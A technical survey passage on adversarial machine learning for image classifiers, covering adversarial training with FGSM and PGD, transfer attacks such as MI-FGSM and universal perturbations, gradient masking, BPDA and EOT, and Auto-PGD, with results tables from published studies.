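Adversarial training is older than PGD. Szegedy and colleagues had mixed adversarial examples into their training data, but generating them with L-BFGS was too slow for extensive experiments. FGSM was fast enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to generate new examples against the current weights throughout training. They minimised the average of the losses on the original image and its FGSM version. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, this reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still overconfident, averaging 81.4% confidence in its remaining mistakes.

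Training on random noise of the same size did not have this effect. Networks trained with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still had an error rate of 86.2% on FGSM images, and those trained with uniform noise had 90.4%. In many cases, random noise has almost no effect on the output, so the network learns little from it about which changes to the image increase the loss most.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues extended adversarial training to ImageNet. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions, made with one step towards the least likely class. They also varied ε from image to image, because training with a fixed ε made a network robust only at that value. The resulting network was less than one percentage point less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary one. Its accuracy under attack at 16/255 was as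 follows:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step images |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Basic iterative | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Training on one-step adversarial examples worked against one-step attacks but gave practically no protection against iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suggested that much larger networks might be needed.

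### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on FGSM images instead, its accuracy was 88.7% on FGSM images at 8/255 but 76.6% on unaltered images. They called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and its single sign step produces a simple, predictable pattern from which the network can learn to infer the label.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" defines a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it. The effect disappeared with an attack that did not use the true label. A network trained and tested with steps towards the least likely class had 77.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.4% under attack at 8/255. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. For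 one-step tests, the paper recommends replacing the true label with the network's prediction.

Label leaking explains little of the fall in error, from 89.4% to 17.9%, that Goodfellow and colleagues achieved on MNIST with adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the trained network and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images.

On CIFAR-10, however, training on FGSM images failed completely. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on unaltered, FGSM and PGD images, and measured its accuracy under attack at 8/255:

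| Attack | Ordinary training | FGSM training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 32.7% | 95.1% | 56.1% |
| Small random step, then FGSM | 25.1% | 95.0% | 60.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 4.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 3.5% | 0.0% | 45.8% |

FGSM almost never fooled the FGSM-trained network, but seven steps of PGD fooled it on every test image. Adding a small random step before FGSM did not reveal this weakness either, so a random start alone does not make a one-step test reliable.

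### Training on PGD images

For each batch, PGD training first looks for a perturbation δ that maximises the loss, then updates the weights θ as if the altered images were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring how the best perturbation would change with the weights. It states that, under certain conditions, the gradient of the maximised loss with respect to θ equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the maximising δ, with δ held fixed.

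These conditions do not strictly hold here, because ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate local maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied partly on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. They did not use restarts during training, because each image gets a new random start each time it is used. Even without restarts, seven PGD steps and one weight update require about eight times as many forward and backward passes as ordinary training.

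Network size also mattered. Small MNIST networks could learn to classify unaltered digits, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every image. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised a PGD-trained network's accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% on unaltered images, and from 43.7% to 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues' explanation is that separating whole regions around the images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone.

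Training the wide CIFAR-10 network for robustness lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by almost eight percentage points compared with ordinary training, and 20-step PGD still fooled it on more than half the test set.

The MNIST results were much better, partly because the task allows a simple defence. Mądry and colleagues found that the network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer. Each had a single non-zero weight, followed by a ReLU, so it ignored a pixel until its brightness passed a threshold. Such a filter removes small changes to a black background. Its derivative is also zero below the threshold, so it gives a gradient attack no direction there. CIFAR-10 photographs have many intermediate pixel values, so a threshold would remove much of the picture along with the perturbation. Even on MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε exceeded the 0.3 used in training.

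### Accuracy under longer attacks

The measured robustness of the MNIST network depended on how much computation the attack used. An ordinary network of the same design had only 6.4% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3. The PGD-trained network had the following results at the same budget:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
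| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The error rate rose from 4.4% under FGSM to 10.7% under the longest attack, with the same network and budget. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without the number of steps and restarts. Mądry and colleagues released both networks and invited others to attack them, and *MNIST Challenge* (2017) has a leaderboard of the results.

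FGSM can also give accuracy figures that are impossibly high as measures of robustness. Mądry and colleagues cite a 2015 result in which Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, using only FGSM as the attack. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give all these identical images the same label, so it can be right for at most one class.

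Adding steps eventually stops helping, even when stronger attacks exist. You and Lee trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD and tested it at 8/255. Its accuracy was 52.99% with 10 steps, 52.30% with 20, and 51.82% with 50 steps and 10 restarts. The last setting used 50 times as many gradients as the first but lowered accuracy by only 1.17 percentage points. AutoAttack, which does not rely on cross-entropy alone, reduced it to 48.33%.

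The same experiments show that one-step training has improved since 2017. Models can suddenly lose their robustness to PGD during one-step training, a failure now called catastrophic overfitting, and researchers have developed several ways to prevent it. One method, N-FGSM, adds stronger random noise before the step and does not clip the perturbation afterwards. In You and Lee's tests, it reached 45.17% accuracy under AutoAttack after 0.58 hours of training, while PGD training reached 48.33% after 2.34 hours.

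## Adversarial images that fool models they were not made on, 2013 to 2026

Unlike FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, a transfer attack does not need the gradients of the model that the attacker wants to fool. The attacker computes an adversarial image on a model they have, the surrogate, and gives it to the target, whose weights they may never see. Early transfer attacks usually failed on large networks. Since 2017, researchers have changed how the attack calculates its gradients, and the best methods now fool most undefended ImageNet classifiers at a budget of 16/255.

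### Transfer between MNIST classifiers

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples on each of their six MNIST classifiers and tested them on the other five. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the images made on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. Those images had an average distortion of 0.065. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the smaller network, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of only 5%. The larger network misclassified 6.6% of the images made on the smaller one.

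Some of the other figures are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear. For example, the linear classifier with the strongest weight decay mislabelled 23.8% of the images made on the 200-unit network, but it also mislabelled 21.2% of the unaltered training images.

Szegedy and colleagues then trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. Adversarial examples from the first caused a 5.9% error rate in the second, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of 0.1 caused 2.7%. L-BFGS images lie just past the surrogate's boundary, so a target with a slightly different boundary may still label them correctly. Raising Carlini and Wagner's κ helps with transfer because it pushes the image further into the wrong class.

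### Why separately trained models can agree

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attribute transfer to models learning similar decision boundaries around the same image. The boundaries need not be very similar. Suppose the surrogate and the target are linear, with weights w and v. An FGSM perturbation made on the surrogate changes the target's score by

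ε Σ_i v_i · sign(w_i)

If every v_i has magnitude m and a share q of the signs match, this equals εmn(2q − 1), where n is the number of input values. In the earlier example with 150,528 values, weights of 0.01 and a budget of one grey level, matching every sign shifts the score by 5.9. Matching only 55% still shifts it by 0.59, about 39 times the typical shift from random signs.

Models trained for the same task might agree this much because they all learn patterns that predict the same labels. The non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues fit this explanation. Several networks will probably learn the same features, so a perturbation that reverses those features can mislead all of them.

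### Why repeated steps can transfer poorly

A surrogate's gradient also reflects details that no other model shares, and an attack that takes many steps can exploit them. Dong and colleagues measured this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all their models classified correctly. They used a budget of 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. These are their 2017 success rates for images made on Inception v3:

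| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterative FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Iterative FGSM, also called the basic iterative method, fooled the surrogate every time but fooled the other models less often than single-step FGSM did. Its success on those models fell gradually as the number of steps rose from one to ten. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting in training. At each step the attack follows the surrogate's current gradient, and it can end in a small region where only the surrogate gives a wrong label.

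The pattern has exceptions. Images made on Inception v4 fooled Inception v3 in 35.8% of cases with the iterative attack and 32.7% with FGSM.

### Momentum

Dong and colleagues' correction, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), takes each step in a direction that combines the current gradient with earlier ones:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇_x L(x_t, y) / ‖∇_x L(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

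The attack starts with g_0 = 0 and sets α = ε/T, so the perturbation cannot exceed ε, although the image still needs clipping to the valid pixel range. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm stops one step with an unusually large gradient from outweighing the others. The decay factor μ controls how much earlier gradients count. With μ = 0, the method is the ordinary iterative attack, and with μ = 1, all normalised gradients count equally. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that transfer was best at about 1.

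Suppose an attack on two pixel values has μ = 1, a budget of six grey levels and three steps of two levels each. If the plain attack met the same gradients, the two attacks would change the pixels as follows:

| Step | Gradient | Normalised gradient | Accumulated g | Total change with momentum | Total change without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
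| 2 | (−1, 4) | (−0.20, 0.80) | (0.55, 1.05) | (4, 4) | (0, 4) |
| 3 | (−2, −3) | (−0.40, −0.60) | (0.15, 0.45) | (6, 6) | (−2, 2) |

The plain attack reverses a pixel's direction whenever its gradient changes sign, while momentum keeps each of the two pixels moving in one direction. Dong and colleagues also found that successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions with momentum. They argue that this helps the attack escape regions peculiar to the surrogate.

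The paper also mentions a simpler explanation, which is that momentum makes the perturbation larger in the ℓ2 norm for the same ℓ∞ budget. In the example, the perturbation's ℓ2 length is 8.5 grey levels with momentum and 2.8 without. The paper's success rates do not show how much of the improvement comes from better directions and how much from larger perturbations.

### Resized and shifted images

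*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes two other methods, which change the image on which the attack calculates its gradient. One, the diverse inputs method, resizes the image to a random size at each step and pads it to a fixed size before computing the gradient. A perturbation that works only when its pixels line up exactly with the surrogate's filters fails after these changes, so the attack produces one that depends less on alignment.

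The translation-invariant method looks for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow. But a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so the gradient for a slightly shifted copy is roughly the original gradient shifted by the same amount. The method therefore computes one gradient and blurs it with a Gaussian kernel, which approximates averaging the gradients of all the copies.

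For example, three neighbouring gradient entries might be 4, −1 and 4. Weighting the middle entry by one half and its neighbours by a quarter each changes the middle entry to 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Its sign is now positive, so all three pixels move in the same direction and the perturbation becomes smoother.

### Several surrogates at once

An image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. Dong and colleagues combined surrogates in three ways, by averaging their logits, probabilities or losses. They attacked three networks at a time and tested the images on a fourth. With Inception v3 as the target, MI-FGSM succeeded on 87.9% of images with averaged logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses. The best single surrogate reached 69.8%. Averaging logits also worked best on the other three targets.

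The cross-entropy gradient may be one reason. When the attack averages losses, a surrogate that is still almost certain of the correct label contributes a tiny gradient, even though it is the furthest from being fooled. Averaging logits instead produces one set of probabilities for the whole group, so a surrogate's own confidence does not by itself shrink its gradient.

Dong and colleagues also attacked three networks that had undergone ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on other models to the training data. They used MI-FGSM to make images on six surrogates, including two of these networks, and the images fooled the third 23.3% to 40.3% of the time, depending on which network was the target. MI-FGSM won both attack contests at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference.

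### One perturbation for many images

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, instead looked for a single δ that changes the label of most images. Their algorithm builds it from a set of training photographs:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Take the next photograph and add δ. If this already changes its label, move on.
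3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find a short extra perturbation that changes the label, and add it to δ.
4. Project δ back onto the budget.
5. Keep going through the photographs until δ changes the labels of the desired share.

The experiment used 10,000 training photographs and tested the result on 50,000 others, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, including images the network had already mislabelled.

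| Network on which they made δ | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |

A network can have many universal perturbations. Processing the photographs in a different order produced nearly perpendicular ones, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1. Training VGG-F for five more epochs on images with universal perturbations added reduced the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation only from 93.7% to 76.2%. The rate was 80.0% after another round of training.

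Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest adversarial perturbation for each of many photographs to explain why one universal perturbation works on so many images. These vectors lay mostly in a small subspace, so the directions that lead to a wrong label are similar from one photograph to the next. On CaffeNet, they compared perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 2,000 on the 0 to 255 scale. A random direction in the whole image space fooled the network on 10% of images. A random direction in a 100-dimensional subspace fooled it on nearly 38% of images not used to find the subspace, and the universal perturbation fooled it on about 85%.

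Universal perturbations may need very little data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of test images with a perturbation computed from 500 photographs, fewer than one per class. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) reports a 56% fooling rate from as few as 16 images. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) sought a perturbation that strongly activates the network's layers, and used no photographs. Its fooling rate was 81.6% on VGG-F but 47.1% on VGG-16.

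Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, point out that different images can move δ in conflicting directions in the original algorithm, so the updates oscillate and may settle on a poor result.

### A common test for transfer attacks

By 2026, researchers had published more than a hundred transfer attacks, often testing them with different models and settings. Wang and colleagues ran many of them under the same conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a budget of 16/255 and, in most tests, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Untargeted attacks took ten steps. The targets were three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to relate them to one another.

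The averages below leave out ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues' own averages include it, which makes transfer look more successful than it is.

| Attack | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2% | 16.0% | 28.9% |
| Iterative FGSM | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| Translation-invariant | 47.9% | 18.5% | 37.7% |
| Diverse inputs | 64.8% | 40.5% | 38.1% |
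| Variance tuning | 65.0% | 46.7% | 40.8% |
| MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| DRA | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% |

The translation-invariant and diverse inputs attacks also use momentum. Blurring the gradient improved MI-FGSM's results against the defences but slightly weakened it against ordinary models. Variance tuning corrects each gradient with gradients from nearby points. MEF searches for an image whose neighbours also have a high loss. Such an image should transfer better because, if the target's loss surface is slightly displaced from the surrogate's, a broad peak is more likely than a narrow one to overlap the corresponding peak. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate to bring its gradients closer to those of the data distribution, and OPS combines image transformations with random perturbations.

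A basic ensemble attack using all four convolutional networks as surrogates had an average success rate of 54.4% on vision transformers, compared with 22.8% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. The best ensemble method, MBA, reached 71.0%, but this was well below what OPS achieved with one surrogate.

Wang and colleagues' figures for the defences can overstate how well an attack works, because every wrong label counts as a success, even if the target also mislabels the unaltered photograph. Against the adversarially trained network, iterative FGSM scored 39.7% and the much stronger MEF only 47.6%. Most of these successes are probably images that the network gets wrong anyway. In the targeted tests, where a success requires one particular wrong label, almost every attack scored below 1% against the same network. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem by using only images that every model classified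 correctly.

### Faults in earlier comparisons

Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks were weaker than older ones that the newer papers had left out of their comparisons. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM both did worse than the earlier variance-tuning method, and AI-FGTM did slightly worse than plain MI-FGSM. Some papers also compared image-transformation attacks with attacks that only change the gradient update, although an attacker can combine the two.

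Other details can distort the results too. Newer ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used model library, are more robust than the old ones, so the same attack can score differently depending on which weights are used. Several papers tested floating-point images, which leaves out the rounding that occurs when images are saved, so Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as files before testing them. They also ask researchers to report computation, since many newer attacks compute several gradients at each step. Their table compares attacks with the same number of steps, so it does not show which is best for the same amount of computation.

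Their results do not match their conclusion that image-transformation attacks designed to produce a chosen label generally outperform those designed to produce any wrong label. The best method in that test was L2T, which was designed to produce any wrong label and averaged 56.6%, including the surrogate. The best method designed for a chosen label, Everywhere, averaged 41.3%.

### Convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP

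Transfer between different types of network depends heavily on the method. *NAT* (2025) trained a generator, a network that produces perturbations directly, using the convolutional network VGG-16 as the surrogate. With one attempt per image, it fooled 16 convolutional networks 84.0% of the time on average, but seven transformers only 25.0%. With 40 attempts, the figure for transformers rose to 53.5%. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) used a transformer, DeiT-B, as the surrogate and reported an average success rate of 93.58% across convolutional and transformer targets. The two papers used different methods as well as different surrogates, so their results don't show that transfer from transformers is easier in general.

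Transformers may also share weaknesses with one another. In tests on medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found transfer rates of 91.1% to 93.4% between vision transformers and 72% to 82.4% between convolutional networks. It also found that visibly distorted images and nearly unchanged ones could have similar success rates, so the rate alone is a poor measure of whether a person would notice the attack.

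*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) extended universal perturbations to CLIP, a type of model with one encoder for images and another for text. CLIP is trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. It can then classify a picture by comparing the picture's vector with the vectors of written class names, without training on those classes. This is called zero-shot classification.

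The attack looks for one δ, with a budget of 12/255, that makes each altered image's vector as different as possible from the original's. Computing gradients for dozens of encoders at every step would take a lot of computation, so Huang and colleagues assembled collections of 16, 32 and 64 encoders and used 4, 8 and 16 of them at a time. Their selection rule favours encoders that δ has not yet fooled well and gives a bonus to those it has rarely used. They report that larger collections produced perturbations that transferred better, including to systems that caption images or answer questions about them. The selection rule was not the main reason for the attack's success.

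### Transfer rates and white-box robustness

A transferred image that stays within the budget and fools the target is as much an adversarial example as one made with the target's own gradients. A high transfer rate is therefore good evidence that a model is not robust, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that it is. In Wang and colleagues' tests, MI-FGSM images from ResNet-50 fooled the vision transformer ViT only 14.5% of the time. At the same budget, ATT, an attack that used ViT's own gradients, fooled it every time. The MI-FGSM rate was low because ResNet-50 was a poor surrogate for that attack, and ViT had no real robustness at this budget.

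For the same reason, transfer rates are an unreliable way to rank models. Images made with MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 fooled Inception v3 more often than the transformer Swin (37.4% against 28.1%), but images made with ATT on ViT fooled Swin more often (81.6% against 63.0%).

Adversarially trained models are harder to attack directly, but they can be better surrogates for attacking other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial images made on them transferred better than images made on ordinary models, both within and between convolutional networks and transformers.

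Transfer attacks can also reveal a faulty white-box test. An attacker with the target's gradients should do at least as well as one without them, so if transferred images succeed more often at the same perturbation budget, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples.

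## Defences that hide gradients, and attacks built to test them, 2018 to 2026

A white-box attack can miss nearby adversarial examples because the model's gradients give it no useful direction towards them. This is called gradient masking. Defensive distillation relied on it, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that most of the new defences they examined did too. Researchers have since developed ways to recover a usable gradient, checks for failed attacks, and a standard suite of attacks that needs no tuning.

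### Three ways to lose a gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They divide it into shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, either because part of the classifier is not differentiable or because its arithmetic is numerically unstable. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. All values between 0.45 and 0.55 become 0.5, so the derivative is zero across that interval, and backpropagation returns zero for every pixel. The classifier is still sensitive to the image, because raising a value from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, five times the original change.

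Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness when they classify an image. Suppose a defence picks one of two versions of the image with equal probability, and the loss gradient for a certain pixel is 3 in one version and −1 in the other. The average gradient is 1, so raising the pixel's value raises the loss on average. An attack that uses the gradient from only one randomly picked version gets the wrong sign half the time.

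Vanishing and exploding gradients, which are useless to an attack, arise when a defence runs many computations in a row, for example by repeatedly adjusting the image before classifying it. Over 100 rounds, halving the derivative each time shrinks the gradient to about 10⁻³⁰ of its original size, while multiplying it by 1.5 each time makes the gradient about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as large.

### A smooth stand-in on the backward pass

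Athalye and colleagues handle shattered gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real classifier on the forward pass, including the step that has no useful derivative. On the backward pass, it replaces that step with a smooth function that gives similar outputs.

The simplest case is a defence that applies some function g to the image before the classifier f, where g(x) is close to x. Rounding and JPEG compression are both of this kind. The stand-in for g is then the identity function, whose derivative is 1, so

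∇_x f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_u f(u), computed at u = g(x)

In the rounding example, the attack computes the gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded one. Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

Other defences need a stand-in of their own. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, with the aim of breaking the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. The k-th entry jumps from 0 to 1 at k/10 and is flat everywhere else. The stand-in for it is

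min(max(x_i − k/10, 0), 1)

which has a derivative of 1 wherever x_i exceeds k/10. For a value of 0.66, the first six entries therefore pass the gradient back to the pixel and the other four do not. The paper describes the real encoding as this function rounded down, but it has to be rounded up to give the right zeros and ones.

On CIFAR-10, thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), but BPDA reduced this to 0%. The designers reported 80% when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, and BPDA reduced this to 30%. In the same study, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 47% without the encoding. The encoding made adversarial training less effective, probably because the network trained against the designers' weaker attack.

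The forward pass has to go through the real defence, with the smooth function used only in the backward pass, so that the attack computes its gradients from what the classifier actually receives. Athalye and colleagues tried using the smooth function in both directions and found the attack many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against another defence.

### Averaging over the randomness

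For stochastic gradients, the attack uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which raises the average loss over the defence's random choices t:

∇_x E_t[L(t(x), y)] = E_t[∇_x L(t(x), y)]

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so at each step the attack draws several random versions and averages their gradients. In the example with gradients of 3 and −1, a single draw has the wrong sign 50% of the time, but the mean of ten draws does so about 5% of the time.

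Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off units inside the network. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. An EOT attack that used ten gradients per step reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031.

Another defence resizes an ImageNet photograph to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame, which gives 12,528 combinations. The designers considered it computationally impossible to attack a large number of them at once. Their strongest attack used a small fixed set and left 32.8% accuracy, because the perturbation overfitted to that set. Athalye and colleagues instead optimised over the whole distribution of transformations and reduced accuracy to 0%.

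They also describe a remedy for vanishing and exploding gradients. If the defence g changes the image through a long loop, the attacker can look for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attack then searches over z and doesn't have to differentiate through the loop. In practice, BPDA can also bypass such a loop by treating it as one step with a simple stand-in.

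### What happened to the ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted for the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The table gives the accuracy each defence kept under attack, without added adversarial training.

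| Defence | What hides the gradient | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Pixel values become zeros and ones | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compression, cropping or random rebuilding of the image | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random removal of units | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | A new size and position each time | EOT | 0% |
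| Local intrinsic dimensionality | A detector that uses distances to neighbouring inputs | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Step-by-step correction by a generative model | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Search for the closest image a generator can produce | BPDA | 55% |

Including the detector in the fifth row is slightly unfair, since its designers had not proposed it as a defence. It failed even against attackers who ignored it and made the original classifier very confident in the wrong label.

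Defense-GAN partly withstood attack. Its generator can produce adversarial examples, and a perfect search for the generator's closest match to an input would return those images unchanged. The actual search is imperfect and alters them, which makes many attacks fail. The attack that worked around this succeeded 45% of the time.

Both papers that did not rely on obfuscated gradients used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed accuracy of either defence.

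### Signs that an attack has failed

High accuracy under attack can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is stuck. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of a stuck attack, each a result that a well-functioning attack could not produce.

An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single-step attack, because it can take the same step and then continue. If FGSM succeeds more often than PGD, PGD has probably got stuck at a poor local maximum. A white-box attack should also do at least as well as adversarial images transferred from another model, but in the thermometer encoding paper, transferred images reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

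Two of the signs concern the budget. One is that success does not rise as ε grows, even though every perturbation within a small budget is also within a larger one. The other is that the attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the perturbation, when it could replace the image with a picture of something else. The remaining sign is that random search, with perhaps 100,000 samples per image, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.

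These signs show that the attack has missed adversarial examples, but they don't always show why. PGD with steps that are too short can do worse than FGSM even on a model with good gradients. A defence can also mask its gradients without producing any of the five signs.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of advice into six automatic tests, each with a suggested repair.

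| Failure | How the test detects it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | Random changes within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 alter the loss by 10% or more on average | EOT |
| Discarded success | An earlier image on the attack's path was adversarial, but the final one is not | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a larger step size |
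| Attack on the wrong model | The image fools the surrogate but not the defended model | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Poor local optimum | An attack without a budget fails | A different loss |

The discarded successes came from a common bug. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the classifier. On one defence with a very jagged loss, this happened for 23% of the images.

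Some repairs to the attacks were simple. One ensemble defence was reported to be highly robust against PGD with ten steps. In the re-test, the same attack left 48% accuracy, and the test for an unfinished search flagged every image. Increasing the number of steps to 100 reduced accuracy to 0%.

Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack may still exist when no test fires. The last test can also be hard to interpret when it fires. On six published robust models, attacks without a budget failed for at least two of the ten images tried, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. These failures show that the attacks can get stuck, but not how much a better attack would lower the accuracy at 8/255.

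### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, took a different approach. Many failed evaluations had used badly chosen settings, so they designed an attack that chooses its own. In Auto-PGD, the user sets only the number of steps. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each step is:

z = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)))

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + 0.75 · (z − x_t) + 0.25 · (x_t − x_{t−1}))

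The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous movement. If a pixel just rose by 4 grey levels and the PGD step would lower it by 8, the pixel moves by 0.75 × (−8) + 0.25 × 4 = −5 levels. This momentum steadies the early part of the attack, when the steps are very large.

The step size α starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range at once. At certain checkpoints, the attack decides whether to halve it. For a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores for a long time before it begins to refine. It halves α if either of these conditions holds:

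1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The attack did not halve α at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

For example, at least 17 of the first 22 steps must raise the loss for α to pass the first condition. After each halving, the attack restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. With ε = 8/255, α starts at 16/255, and three halvings bring it to 2/255, the fixed value that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

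Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum. On 32 of 43 models, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left lower accuracy than the best of the six. The average difference was small, with 54.00% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that was most often the best. Changing the loss had a much larger effect than switching from PGD to Auto-PGD.

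### Why cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits

Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 does not change any predicted label, so it cannot make the network more robust. It can still stop an attack that uses cross-entropy by making the gradient round to zero, as happened in distilled networks.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. Its accuracy was still 79.67% under cross-entropy Auto-PGD, but other attacks reduced it to about 41%. In a separate test with PGD, dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate measure of robustness.

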